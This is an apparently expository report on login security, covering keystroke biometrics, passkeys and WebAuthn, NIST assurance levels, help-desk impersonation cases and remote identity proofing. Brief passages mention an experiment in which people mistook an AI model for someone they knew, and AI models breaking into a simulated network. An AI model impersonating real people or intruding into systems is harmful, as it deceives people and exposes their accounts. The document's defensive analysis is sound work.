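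Temoshok and colleagues define three assurance levels for logins. The first requires one authentication factor, and the second requires two different ones. The third also requires a phishing-resistant authenticator whose key cannot be copied out of its hardware. Checking for signs of fraud, such as an unfamiliar location, may lower a service's risk, but it can't raise the assurance level, so a correct password entered from the usual city at the usual time is still a first-level login.

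### Catching a takeover after login

*A Review of Several Keystroke Dynamics Methods* concedes that typing is less robust than other biometrics but argues that it can help detect intruders. This is the strongest argument for behavioural authentication, because behaviour can be checked after login. It can therefore reveal someone who sits down at an unlocked computer or takes over a stolen session, which a password check at login can't do. The intruder also has to keep imitating the user. An imitator who passes each check 63% of the time has only about a 1% chance of passing ten in a row, if the checks are independent.

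Repeated checks are unlikely to be fully independent. A program that reproduces the user's rhythm well once can probably do so again, and if it passes each check 99% of the time, it would pass all ten about 90% of the time. Some attackers need only a minute to make one payment. Repeated checks also inconvenience the real user. At a false rejection rate of 1.3% per check, the user would fail at least one of the ten checks about 12% of the time.

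The bigger difficulty is that takeovers are rare. Suppose a bank has a million sessions a day and intruders have taken over 100 of them. It checks each session once, with the error rates from the study of 736 typists. The system catches 99 of the intruders, but it also raises about 13,000 false alarms:

P(takeover | alarm) = (0.0001 × 0.992) / (0.0001 × 0.992 + 0.9999 × 0.013) ≈ 0.76%

Only about one alarm in 132 is real. If the intruders imitate well enough to pass 63% of the time, the system catches 37 of them, and about one alarm in 350 is real. Investigating the false alarms at five minutes each would take over 1,000 hours a day.

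The bank could set a threshold that flags far fewer sessions. If the bell-curve assumption held even for extreme scores, a threshold that wrongly flagged one genuine session in 10,000 would still catch about 82% of intruders who didn't imitate the customer. The bank would then get about 100 false alarms and 82 real ones a day, which a fraud team could handle.

Real users are less predictable than that. In *Keystroke Biometrics*, Tey, Gupta and colleagues tested 111 people and found that background music, exercise and playing a game raised the rate of false rejections by an average of 3.6 to 5 percentage points. If a tenth of the bank's sessions took place under such conditions and had a similar increase, they would add 3,600 to 5,000 false alarms a day. *LABBA* proposes replacing fixed thresholds because people's behaviour changes with their circumstances.

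False alarms matter much less if an alarm only makes the user tap a security key, since thirteen thousand extra taps among a million sessions are a minor nuisance. The key authenticates the user, and the bank uses the behavioural score to decide when to ask for it. An intruder who imitates the user well enough to avoid suspicion won't trigger a request for the key, so the bank should still require it for every large payment.

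### The cost of keeping a profile

A system that recognises people by their behaviour throughout the day has to monitor them continuously. For an employee, this can mean software that registers every keystroke and mouse movement at work. A service can make the monitoring less intrusive, though not end it, by storing only timings or by keeping the profile on the user's device.

Collecting a typing profile also creates a recording that an imitator would otherwise lack. Negi and colleagues expected banks to store typing profiles with outside companies, which protects the profiles from a breach at the bank but not from one at the outside company. Tey and colleagues assumed that attackers had this kind of complete information when they reported a 99% acceptance rate, and they note that an attacker could take it from a compromised biometrics database. Once such a database circulates, its contents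 are public data, and users can't change their typing rhythm as easily as a password.

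## Cryptographic keys and passkeys

A passkey replaces a password with a cryptographic key that the user's device generates at random, so the key has no connection to the user's life, habits or appearance. The private key stays with the user, and the website gets only a public key, which it can use to check a login but not to perform one. A thief who copies the website's database therefore can't log in with the keys in it, whereas a thief who copies a database of typing profiles could imitate the users' typing.

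Passkeys follow the WebAuthn standard, which the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) first published in 2019. WebAuthn is part of FIDO2, a set of specifications from the FIDO Alliance, an industry group. The third version of WebAuthn, W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), came out on August 25, 2026. According to PPC Land's *WebAuthn Level 3 lets one passkey cover at least five related domains*, browsers had worked the way this version describes since 2024.

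### How a login works

To register a passkey, the user opens an account on a site or logs in to an existing one by some other means. The site sends the browser its own name, a random number called the challenge, and a list of the signature algorithms it accepts. The authenticator, which may be a phone, a laptop or a separate security key, asks the user to approve, for example with a fingerprint or PIN. It then creates a pair of keys for that site alone, and the site stores the public key with the account. The procedure does not establish who the user is, so a passkey added to an existing account is only as trustworthy as the login used to add it.

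A later login has five steps:

1. The site sends a new challenge. In W3C's examples this is 32 random bytes, or 256 bits.
2. The browser writes a short record containing the challenge and the address of the site that is asking.
3. The authenticator finds the key that belongs to that site and asks the user to approve the login.
4. The authenticator signs the browser's record together with a record of its own, which contains a scrambled version of the site's name and notes whether the user was present.
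5. The site checks the signature with the public key it stored at registration.

If C is the browser's record and A is the authenticator's, then

signature = Sign(private key, A ∥ SHA-256(C))

The symbol ∥ means that the second item directly follows the first. SHA-256 is a one-way function that turns a record of any length into 256 bits. If anyone changes a single character in either record, the signature no longer matches.

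W3C sets out 25 steps for the site to follow. The most important checks are these:

| The site checks that | Without this check, it might accept |
|---|---|
| The challenge is the one it just sent | A signature from an earlier login |
| The address in the browser's record is one it expects | A login that began on another site |
| The scrambled name matches its own | A signature for a different site |
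| The authenticator recorded that the user was present | A signature that nobody approved |
| The signature matches the stored public key | A signature from somebody else's key |

### Why knowing the user doesn't help

An adversary who has read everything about a person and can copy their voice, face and prose is no closer to forging their cryptographic signature. A typical private key has about 256 random bits, so each guess has roughly a one in 10⁷⁷ chance of being right. If a site's database leaks, the adversary may get the public key, but would still have to solve the mathematical problem that protects the private key.

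Old signatures are useless to an attacker because each one covers a particular challenge. The chance that a new 256-bit challenge repeats a given old one is about one in 10⁷⁷.

Someone who steals the authenticator still has to unlock it with the owner's PIN or biometric. The guidelines by Temoshok and colleagues allow at most ten consecutive wrong PINs, after which the authenticator must stop working. Ten guesses have a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding a random six-digit PIN. The guidelines also permit four-digit PINs, for which the chance is 1 in 1,000.

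### Why a fooled user gives nothing away

Suppose a convincing email leads a bank's customer to a perfect copy of the bank's login page at a slightly different address. The browser asks the authenticator for a key that belongs to the open page's address. The customer has no such key, so the authenticator cannot produce a signature. Even if the impostor site forwards a genuine challenge from the bank, the browser records the impostor's address, and the bank would reject any signed response containing it.

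Phishing resistance protects the login even if the customer is completely convinced that a fake page is real. Temoshok and colleagues define it as a property of the protocol that works "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant". This is valuable against an adversary who can imitate a colleague's email better than any human fraudster, because the quality of the email no longer affects the login. It doesn't protect other secrets, such as a card number that the customer types into the fake page.

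One-time codes from an app or a text message are also random, but the user has to type them in, and nothing in a code ties it to one site. An impostor site that receives the code can pass it to the real site while it is still valid. For this reason, Temoshok and colleagues don't count any authenticator as phishing-resistant if the user enters its output by hand.

A code's randomness matters little once a user is tricked into giving the code away. If one user in ten falls for a message and types in a six-digit code, the attacker's chance of success is one in ten, which is 100,000 times the chance of guessing the code in one try.

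One-time codes resist replay, meaning an attacker can't record a code and reuse it later. But the real site accepts a relayed code because that code hasn't been submitted before.

Codes sent over the telephone network have further weaknesses, and they are the only type of authenticator the guidelines class as "restricted". An organisation that uses them must offer an alternative, warn users about the risks, and plan for a time when the guidelines no longer allow them.

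### Binding a login to the right site

Temoshok and colleagues recognise two ways to make a login phishing-resistant. Passkeys use one of these, verifier name binding, in which the login works only for a verifier with the right name. A passkey for example.com can also work at login.example.com, but no site can claim a passkey for everything ending in ".com".

The latest version of WebAuthn relaxes this slightly for companies with several addresses, such as a retailer with a different site in each country. The company can publish a list of related addresses, and browsers that support the feature must handle at least five distinct names. The browser fetches the list from the site that the passkey belongs to, so an impostor can't add its own address without taking control of that site.

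Name binding assumes that the browser can tell which site has which name. Websites prove their names with certificates from organisations called certificate authorities. If an authority issues a certificate to the wrong party, or somebody steals a certificate, an impostor may be able to appear under the real site's name.

Channel binding, the other method, protects against this. The user's device signs a value unique to its encrypted connection with the verifier. An impostor between the user and the real site has a separate connection to each, and a signature made for the connection with the user is invalid on the connection with the site. US government smart cards work this way. Temoshok and colleagues consider channel binding more secure but accept both.

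Earlier versions of WebAuthn had a field for Token Binding, a form of channel binding. PPC Land reports that the 2026 version reserves the name only to prevent its reuse. Passkeys therefore depend on the certificate system, but an adversary can't defeat that system by studying the user.

### Assurance levels and copied keys

NIST's three assurance levels differ in how much phishing resistance they require. The first requires none. At the second, the service must offer at least one phishing-resistant option, and federal agencies must require their staff and contractors to use one. The third requires every login to be phishing-resistant and to use a non-exportable key, which can't leave its hardware.

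| Authenticator | Resists replay | Resists phishing | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password alone | No | No | 1 |
| Password and one-time code | Yes | No | 2 |
| Synced passkey with a PIN or biometric | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| Passkey in non-exportable hardware with a PIN or biometric | Yes | Yes | 3 |

A synced passkey is one that a provider, such as a phone maker or a password manager, copies between the user's devices, so a new phone can log in to everything the old one could. The 2025 revision of NIST's guidelines was the first to incorporate synced passkeys. They protect against impostor sites as well as hardware-bound passkeys do, because each key still works only for the real site's domain name.

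Synced passkeys can't meet the third level because syncing requires the private key to leave the device. A signature from a non-exportable key shows that a particular device took part in the login, while one from a synced key shows only that some device with a copy did, and the user may not know how many copies exist. A synced passkey's security also depends on the user's account with the provider, including its recovery process.

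Sites can distinguish synced passkeys from device-bound ones by a flag in each login that indicates whether the passkey can be backed up. The authenticator fixes this flag when it creates the key. A second flag indicates whether a backup currently exists. A site that needs stronger evidence can ask the authenticator for a signed attestation at registration, which Temoshok and colleagues recommend for federal enterprise systems.

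Some authenticators count their signatures. If the count does not rise between logins, two copies of the key may be in use, although W3C warns that a malfunction can also be the cause.

*Device-Bound vs. Synced Credentials* (2025) found no academic study of the security of synced passkeys. According to Biometric Update's *Passkeys now pervasive but passwords persist in enterprise authentication*, businesses mostly choose hardware-bound passkeys and consumers choose synced ones. That division makes sense because most consumers face remote attackers who try the same fraud on thousands of people, and a synced passkey stops that as well as a hardware-bound one does. An employee with access to valuable systems may attract someone willing to attack the account that syncs their passkeys.

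### What researchers have proved

In a formal analysis of a protocol, researchers specify exactly what an attacker can do and what counts as a successful attack. They then try to prove that no such attacker can succeed without, for example, forging a signature. *A Security and Usability Analysis of Local Attacks Against FIDO2* (2023) describes such a proof for FIDO2, covering attackers who read network traffic and those who also alter it.

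The same review cites an analysis showing that FIDO2 is not provably secure against malware. It also describes a study of an earlier FIDO protocol that confirmed its security only if the site's identity had been verified, and that didn't examine registration. A formal analysis of another older FIDO protocol identified an attack, and the 2023 paper demonstrated that a version of that attack works in practice against FIDO2.

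*An Analysis of Attack Vectors Against FIDO2 Authentication* (Berladskyy and Aßmuth, 2026) reviews known attacks on passkeys and adds some new ones. It concludes that successful attacks require substantial effort and resources, and that the claim that passkeys resist phishing "largely holds true".

### How many people use passkeys

In May 2026 the FIDO Alliance (2026) estimated that 5 billion passkeys were in use worldwide. This is a count of keys, and one person may have dozens. *The State of Passkeys 2026* (FIDO Alliance, 2026) describes a survey of 11,000 adults in ten countries who regularly log in to online services. Of these, 75% had enabled a passkey on at least one account, and 49% used passkeys regularly, according to the alliance's announcement.

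Records of actual logins show more modest use of passkeys. In October 2025 the FIDO Alliance published data from nine large companies, where 36% of accounts had a passkey but only 26% of sign-ins used one. Muncaster (2026), in *Passkey Authentications Double but Adoption Still Slow*, reports that among users of the password manager Dashlane, passkeys accounted for 28% of logins at Google, 18% at PayPal, 17% at Amazon and 8% at eBay in the year to June 2026. Password manager users probably care more about security than average, so the shares for the general public may be lower.

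Passkey use is growing quickly. Dashlane's monthly passkey logins nearly doubled in a year to 2.5 million. In September 2026 the British government began offering passkeys on its main public login, which has more than 23 million users, according to *UK rolls out passkeys for GOV.UK One Login* (Jadhav, 2026).

### Is the mathematics still hard?

W3C's sample code accepts three signature algorithms. Two use elliptic curves, and the third, RSA, relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime factors of a very large number.

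An elliptic curve comes with a rule for adding two of its points to get a third. The private key is a whole number k, and the public key is the point Q that results from adding a fixed point G to itself k times:

Q = kG

With shortcuts, calculating Q from k takes a few hundred additions, even when k has 77 digits. Finding k from Q on a 256-bit curve takes about √(2²⁵⁶) = 2¹²⁸ steps with the best known general method for ordinary computers. That is 65,536 times NIST's minimum of 2¹¹².

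The belief that no faster method exists rests on decades of failed attempts to find one, but such evidence can mislead. In October 2026, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two standard hypotheses about how hard certain problems are. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened.

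The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. Simple methods take about n² steps, and the hypothesis was that no method could get the exponent below 2. The other problem asks for the shortest route between every pair of points in a network, and its hypothesized minimum exponent was 3. The new algorithms have exponents of 1.9992 and 2.9995. For a list of a billion numbers, the first improvement would save less than 2% of the steps, all else being equal.

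The result doesn't weaken any deployed signature scheme, because none relies on either hypothesis. A signature scheme needs a problem that nobody can solve in practice, while the hypotheses concern only how fast computers can solve problems they already solve routinely.

The two kinds of assumption also differ in how large an improvement it takes to refute them. The hypotheses about 3SUM and shortest routes ruled out even a tiny improvement, so a tiny improvement was enough to disprove them. An equally small improvement in attacks on elliptic curves would hardly matter, because cutting the exponent of 2¹²⁸ by the same proportion as for 3SUM would still leave an attacker with about 2¹²⁷·⁹⁵ steps. To threaten passkeys, a new method would have to be billions of billions of times faster than the best one known.

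That is a good reason not to read too much into the October result, but it doesn't prove that such a method is impossible. Experts had treated the two hypotheses as a foundation for other work, and an AI system found what they had missed. The chance of a similar surprise for elliptic curves is hard to estimate. It would do much more harm than a cracked password, because everyone who used the broken algorithm would be exposed at once.

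Sites could recover by switching algorithms, since each site chooses which algorithms to accept and users can register new keys. The difficulty would be deciding whom to trust during the change, because a login with the old key would no longer prove who the user is.

### Quantum-resistant signatures

Sites may have to switch algorithms anyway. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could quickly solve the elliptic-curve and factoring problems. Such a computer would break all three algorithms in W3C's sample code.

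NIST published its first general-purpose standards for quantum-resistant signatures in August 2024. WebAuthn identifies each algorithm by a number, so adding a new one is fairly simple. But Thiers (2026) points out in *Passkeys in the post-quantum era* that attestation, the certificate system, the secure channels between devices and the hardware itself all have to change too. In September 2026, Thiers still described this as a complex transition that passkeys face.

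Hardware is a problem partly because of signature size. The elliptic-curve signatures in W3C's test examples are 70 to 72 bytes long. A signature from the smallest version of ML-DSA, one of NIST's new standards, is 2,420 bytes, which is a lot for a small security key. ML-DSA also relies on newer mathematical assumptions that researchers have had less time to attack. SLH-DSA, another of the standards, relies only on one-way functions, but its signatures are even larger.

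Login signatures are less urgent to replace than encryption. Someone can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them when a quantum computer becomes available, but a recorded login will be useless by then because its challenge will have expired. Sites still need to replace the old keys and stop accepting them before anyone builds such a computer.

### Flaws in the software

Passkey logins depend on correct software as well as sound mathematics. That includes the software in the site's server, the browser, the operating system and the authenticator. For example, a server that checked the signature but not the challenge would accept a response replayed from an earlier login.

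AI makes such flaws easier to find, so the "substantial effort and resources" that Berladskyy and Aßmuth describe may be less of an obstacle than they were. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network, which had no active defenders, in every completed run.

Defenders can use the same ability, and they can also ask for proofs. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a project with Anthropic's partner Theorem in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases Claude first found and fixed bugs. Work of this kind used to take years, and verifying a single operating-system kernel, seL4, took 20 person-years.

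A test shows that software works on the inputs tried, while a proof covers every input within its stated limits. Those limits can be narrow. One of Anthropic's example proofs shows that certain test programs, built from a library for RISC-V chips, can't crash with a memory error, but it covers only programs that do one thing at a time and inputs up to a set size.

Ruling out memory errors is useful because attackers often exploit them to take over a program. But a server without memory errors could still fail to check the challenge. A proof that the server follows the passkey standard would have to show that it accepts a login only when every W3C check succeeds. Even that proof would not cover faults in the physical chip or older devices that never receive the corrected software.

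Defenders who keep their software up to date probably have the advantage. They can use AI to check their own code before release, and a proof removes a whole class of flaws at once. But an attacker needs only one flaw in one component, and many organisations are slow to install fixes.

### Malware on the device

Malware can undermine a login without using any information about the user or breaking the cryptography. It can't copy a non-exportable key, but an attacker might try to use it to make the authenticator sign something the user never intended.

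Temoshok and colleagues require the authenticator to establish the user's intent at the third assurance level, and recommend it at the second. Pressing a button on a security key establishes intent, but a face scan alone may not, because a phone's front camera can capture the owner's face while they are doing something else.

Pressing a button on an authenticator shows that the user approved a request, but the user also needs to know what they are approving. An authenticator with its own screen, such as a phone, can display which site the request came from. A small security key without a screen relies on the computer to display this, so malware that controls the computer may also control what the user sees. The best protection for the key's owner is a computer that runs only approved software.

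### Stolen sessions

After a successful passkey login, the site usually gives the browser a cookie containing a random secret. The browser sends it back with every request, so the user doesn't have to log in again for each page. If malware copies the cookie, an attacker may be able to use the copy to get into the account without the passkey, because the user has already logged in.

Shorter sessions reduce the damage. The guidelines set these limits on how long a session can last before the user has to log in again:

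| Level | Total time | Time without activity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 days (recommended) | No limit |
| 2 | 24 hours (recommended) | 1 hour (recommended) |
| 3 | 12 hours (required) | 15 minutes (recommended) |

A cookie stolen just after login could therefore work for up to 30 days at the first level and up to 12 hours at the third, which is still plenty of time to copy a mailbox.

Google's version of device-bound sessions, Device Bound Session Credentials, creates a separate key on the user's device when a session begins. The site issues cookies that expire quickly and renews them only if the browser proves that it still has the key. A cookie copied to another computer therefore soon stops working there, but malware that remains on the user's own device can keep using the session.

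A site can also ask for the passkey again before an important action. PPC Land reports that since July 15, 2026, Google Ads has required a passkey for sensitive actions such as changing who has access to an account. Since August 5 it has also required one to create new long-lasting tokens, which let other software into the account. An outsider with only a stolen cookie therefore can't get permanent access.

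### Weaker ways in

Most accounts with a passkey also accept another login method. If a site still accepts a password, an attacker can target that instead, and the account is no safer than before. The user gains only convenience, and perhaps fewer occasions to type the password into the wrong page.

This is common even in organisations that have adopted passkeys. The FIDO Alliance's *The State of Passkeys* (2026) found that 57% of organisations that had deployed passkeys for their staff still relied mainly on phishable sign-in methods. *The people who know passkeys best are still typing passwords* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a survey of security professionals by Yubico and Okta, in which 87% knew about passkeys but 43% still logged in to work with passwords. Yubico sells security keys, so it has an interest in drawing attention to this gap, but the alliance's survey found a similar one.

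Dashlane advises companies to start removing passwords and one-time codes, and to set a date after which passkeys are mandatory. Few have done so. Muncaster gives the example of LY Corporation, which has set a deadline of spring 2027 for Yahoo Japan users.

Companies hesitate to rely on passkeys partly because people lose their devices. A user who loses the phone or security key holding a hardware-bound passkey also loses the passkey, and is locked out if they have no other way to sign in. W3C's backup flags let a site identify accounts that depend on such a passkey and ask their owners in advance to register a second authenticator. A second security key kept at home can serve as a backup without adding a password that an attacker could steal.

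## Opening accounts, recovering them and calling the help desk

A spare security key protects an account only if the organisation refuses to let anyone in without a registered key. Most organisations make exceptions, and an adversary who can't forge a key's signature can try to use them. For example, an employee who has lost a phone can call the help desk, and a customer who has lost every means of signing in can photograph a driving licence to set up access again.

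### The easiest way in

Suppose a company's login uses a key with 256 random bits, and a skilled impersonator can talk its help desk into a reset 5% of the time. The adversary will choose the route that works better, so

P(entry) ≥ max(P(defeating the login), P(defeating recovery)) = 5%

A secret that the adversary can guess 5% of the time has about 4.3 bits of average min-entropy. The account it protects is about that secure, and a longer key wouldn't help.

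If each call has a 5% chance of fooling the help desk, ten independent calls would raise the adversary's chance to 40%. Large employers are in a worse position, because an impostor needs only one employee's account. If the adversary made one call about each of 100 employees, the chance of at least one success would be 99.4%, again assuming independence. To keep that chance below 1%, the help desk could be fooled by no more than about one call in 10,000.

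### What happened at Clorox, Marks and Spencer and the casinos

Clorox, a US maker of cleaning products, outsourced its IT service desk to Cognizant from 2013 to 2023. According to *Clorox Sues Cognizant After Hack Exposes Lapses in Identity Verification*, in Today's General Counsel, agents had to check callers through an internal system called MyID. Clorox says that in August 2023 a criminal posing as an employee got past the desk twice in one day. The agents allegedly reset both passwords and multifactor authentication, so the second factor would have given no protection.

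Clorox's complaint says Cognizant's help desk agents gave passwords to a caller who simply requested them, with "no authentication questions asked", as quoted in Security Boulevard's *Cognizant Agents Gave Hackers Passwords, Clorox Says in Lawsuit* (2025). Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025) gives an employee number and a manager's name as examples of what the agents could have asked for. Those questions might have stopped this caller, but many people's managers are easy to find on a professional networking site.

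Cognizant denies responsibility. Its spokesman told CRN that Clorox had hired it for a narrow range of help-desk work, which it "reasonably performed" (*Clorox Sues Cognizant For Allegedly Providing Network Credentials Without Authentication*). In March 2026 a California judge dismissed a claim of intentional misrepresentation but let most of the $380 million lawsuit continue (Atkins, 2026, *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing*). The ruling does not decide whether Clorox's account is true.

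The British retailer Marks and Spencer (M&S) lost control of some of its systems in April 2025. Its chairman, Archie Norman, told Parliament's Business and Trade Sub-Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2025) that the intruders got in on April 17 through "sophisticated impersonation" and that the company noticed two days later. He said they had posed as a particular person "with their details" and that a third party was involved, but he did not name the third party or say that the impostor had called a help desk. About 50,000 people worked on M&S's systems, and Norman said an attacker needed to get lucky with only one of them. M&S estimated the lost profit at £300 million before insurance and other recoveries.

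Intruders breached two casino companies in September 2023. Caesars Entertainment told the US securities regulator that its intruders had used social engineering against an outsourced IT support vendor. MGM Resorts put the damage to its earnings at about $100 million. Press reports traced the MGM intrusion to a help-desk call, but the company's financial disclosure did not describe how it began.

None of these cases required superhuman inference. They also can't show how often impostors fool help desks, because failed calls rarely become public.

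### Proving identity through a phone camera

An organisation could make a caller who has lost everything prove their identity as a new customer would. Remote identity proofing usually goes like this:

1. The applicant photographs a driving licence or passport. Software looks for signs of forgery and compares the printed text with any barcode or machine-readable lines.
2. The service checks the name, date of birth, address and document number against the issuer's records or another reliable source.
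3. The applicant takes a selfie, and the service runs liveness detection on it.
4. Software or a trained employee compares the selfie with the portrait on the document.
5. The service sends a notice to an address it has checked and registers the applicant's authenticator.

Public traces and generated images weaken the first four steps to different degrees:

| Step | What the adversary can supply | What can still stop it |
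|---|---|---|
| Document | A realistic image with a real person's details | Flaws in the image, or a signature from the issuer |
| Record check | Correct details from public traces | Details that the adversary can't find |
| Selfie | A copy of the real person's face | Liveness detection and a trusted camera |
| Comparison | A face that resembles the portrait | A portrait from the issuer instead of the document |

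These steps depend on each other more than the list suggests. If a forged licence shows the impostor's own face, the selfie check passes because the selfie is a genuine picture of a live person who matches the portrait. The record check also passes if the printed details belong to a real person. Only detecting the forged document would then stop the impostor. Comparing the selfie with a portrait from the issuer's records would solve this. Temoshok and colleagues allow that comparison, but they also accept the portrait on the document.

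Their guidelines prohibit verifying identity with knowledge questions, though services may still use the answers as one sign of possible fraud. Knowing a Social Security number does not count as evidence of identity or prove possession of the card.

The guidelines also warn that forged media can defeat every kind of remote proofing, including a live video call with a trained employee. Services must look for virtual cameras and tampered phones, and analyse all submitted images for signs of manipulation. On video calls, employees must watch for clues such as delays and mismatched skin tones, and the process must include unpredictable requests, such as asking the person to move an object in front of their face.

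These measures help against today's imperfect fakes, but an adversary with a perfect real-time imitation could perform any requested movement without a visible flaw. Authenticating the camera would help more, but the guidelines only recommend it. NIST treats AI as a tool that makes existing threats, such as forged documents, more effective, and does not set separate controls for it.

### How well the checks work

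The US Department of Homeland Security has tested commercial products for each part of this process. It tested seven companies' document-checking products on real Maryland and California licences and on fakes made with the help of a government laboratory. Only two met the department's limit on accepting fakes, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. One product rejected 0.6% of real documents but accepted 13.8% of the fakes. Another rejected over 97% of real documents and still accepted more than 10% of the fakes.

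Liveness detectors did somewhat better. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* describes tests of 18 products. Three of the six that required users to perform an action met the limit on accepting attacks. One of the twelve that required no action also met it, accepting 1.7% of attacks and rejecting fewer than 0.5% of real people. Matching a selfie to a document was the easiest part. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* describes a test of this with 1,632 volunteers. Ten of the 16 products met every minimum standard, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*.

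Document checking is the weakest component, and it is the one that an impostor using their own face has to defeat. NIST allows document checkers to accept up to 10% of fakes. That limit came from an earlier round of the Department of Homeland Security's tests, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment*. If each check accepted 10% of fakes, someone who applied to ten services with independent checks would have a 65% chance of fooling at least one.

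Fakes from unfamiliar programs may be harder to catch. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (Das, Kumar C and Ramachandra, 2026) tested publicly available detection models on synthetic identity cards they had not been trained on. At settings meant to favour security, even the best models missed more than 25% of the fakes. The paper also found that image generators make recurring mistakes when they alter text in non-Latin scripts. Detectors can use those mistakes as evidence for now, but newer generators may not make them.

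Forged documents are already cheap. Das and colleagues describe OnlyFake, an underground site that sold realistic fake passports and licences for about $15 each. Its operator pleaded guilty after selling more than 10,000. Das and colleagues also put US identity fraud in 2024 at about $27 billion, with 18 million victims. For AI-related cybercrime in 2025, they cite more than 22,000 complaints and losses above $800 million. Both totals include many crimes unrelated to forged documents, so they are weak evidence of how often remote proofing fails.

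### Real people who fail

Strict checks also keep out people who are telling the truth. In *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024), 3,991 people tried five commercial products on their own phones. The products wrongly rejected between 10.5% and 53.1% of them. One product rejected Black participants and people with darker skin significantly more often than its average.

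Bad lighting can make liveness detectors reject more real people. In *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026) tested nine commercial detectors with 634 volunteers. Their statistical model predicts that a typical detector would reject 1.4% of real people in office lighting and 5.4% in near darkness. Only one of the nine kept that rate below 3% on every phone and in every condition.

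If a million people applied through the best product in the study by Fatima and colleagues, about 105,000 would need another way to prove who they are. With so many honest applicants failing, staff can't treat a failed check as strong evidence of fraud. An impostor who fails the automated check can ask for the same alternative, so the service is no more secure than the way staff handle these cases.

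### Employees who don't exist

Employers face the same problem when they hire remote workers. In July 2024 KnowBe4, a company that trains people to recognise online fraud, disclosed that it had hired a North Korean as a software engineer. He had used an American's stolen identity and a photograph altered with AI. He passed four video interviews, and a background check found nothing wrong because the identity belonged to a real person. The company became suspicious when the laptop it had sent him began loading malicious software.

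In another case, a US court sentenced an Arizona woman in July 2025 to eight and a half years in prison for helping North Koreans get remote jobs at 309 American companies. According to the Justice Department, the scheme used 68 stolen identities and brought in more than $17 million. She kept many of the companies' laptops in her home, so the workers appeared to be in the United States.

Strong authentication can't correct a mistake made at hiring. If the employer mails a security key to an impostor, every later login proves only that the same impostor has returned. Requiring new employees to collect their key in person, from someone who examines their documents, would at least force the fraudsters to send a person who matches the documents.

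### Judging the recovery routes

The four recovery routes that Temoshok and colleagues recognise fail under different conditions:

| Route | Main protection | How an adversary could still succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Saved code | At least 64 random bits, kept offline | Stealing the code or tricking the user into revealing it |
| Code sent to an address on file | Control of the phone, mailbox or postal address | Taking over the address or persuading the user to pass the code on |
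| Code sent to a trusted contact | The contact's judgement | Convincing the contact that the user is asking |
| Repeated identity proofing | The document and face checks | Forging the document or imitating the user |

A saved code is the best of the four. After 100 guesses, an adversary would have less than one chance in 10¹⁷ of finding it, whatever the user has posted online. The service must replace the code after use and store only a scrambled version. A fake recovery page can still trick the user into typing in the code.

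A code sent to an address is random too, but its security depends on who controls that address. The code expires after 10 minutes if sent by text or voice call, 24 hours if sent by email and 21 days if sent by post within the contiguous United States. A short expiry gives an attacker less time to guess or steal the code, but it doesn't help if the attacker already controls the mailbox. An attacker might gain that control through the mailbox's own recovery process.

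Letters are harder to intercept at scale than email. Temoshok and colleagues therefore accept a code sent by post as a way to verify identity, but they warn about relatives who open the letter and fraudulent requests to forward mail.

Account recovery through trusted contacts is much weaker against an adversary who can imitate the user. Public photographs and posts may reveal who the user's close friends are, and a friend who hears a familiar voice in distress will want to help. In the *IMPersona* experiment, people often mistook an AI model for someone they knew. The code doesn't help the friend check who is asking for it. Services that offer this should remind users once a year to review their contacts, though a good imitation can still fool a contact on an up-to-date list.

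Repeating identity proofing brings back all the weaknesses of the original process. If the organisation kept a good biometric sample or copy of the document, it may repeat only the final verification, which can be a comparison of faces. At NIST's 7% limit for accepting copies, an account has about 3.8 bits of protection against someone with a good copy of the owner's face, even if the owner normally logs in with a 256-bit key.

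### When one route is not enough

For recovering accounts with two-factor login, Temoshok and colleagues require two recovery codes obtained by different routes, one code plus an authenticator the user still has, or repeated identity proofing. If an adversary could get one code 5% of the time and the other 20% of the time, the chance of getting both would be 1% if the two were independent. But the same research about the user might help with both, so the chance could be as high as 5%.

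Two codes improve security only if the organisation doesn't offer an easier alternative. The guidelines let users choose to repeat identity proofing instead, and let organisations design their own methods, such as speaking to an employee, if they analyse and document the risk. A help-desk call can therefore comply with the guidelines and still be the easiest way for an attacker to get into an account.

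Even at NIST's highest login level, the recovery rules are the same as for ordinary two-factor accounts if the organisation originally checked the owner's identity at one of the two lower proofing levels. An owner who lost a hardware key could then recover access through a remote document and face check.

Only accounts proofed at the highest identity level have a stricter recovery rule. Their owners must first prove their identity in person, or on equipment that the organisation controls, and leave a biometric sample. Recovery then requires a new sample that matches the first. It would be safer to take the new sample on the organisation's equipment too, because a remote check would again have to tell a real face from a copy.

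### Recovery that can withstand imitation

Registering a second key avoids most of these problems. Suppose a service has a million users and each key has an independent 5% chance of being lost in a year. With one key each, about 50,000 people would lose access. With two, about 2,500 would lose both, even if nobody replaced a lost key during the year. The service could then check those 2,500 people more slowly and carefully before restoring their access.

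A second security key costs extra, and people have to register both keys with every service. If they keep both on the same keyring, they can lose them together. A saved random code is cheaper and nearly as hard to infer, but people can lose the paper it's written on, and those who move house often or share a room may have nowhere safe to keep it.

Checking a digital signature can replace searching an identity document for visual flaws. The issuer signs the holder's details and portrait. A forger can generate a convincing picture of a passport but can't change the name or portrait in the signed data without invalidating the signature. Electronic passports and some mobile driving licences work this way.

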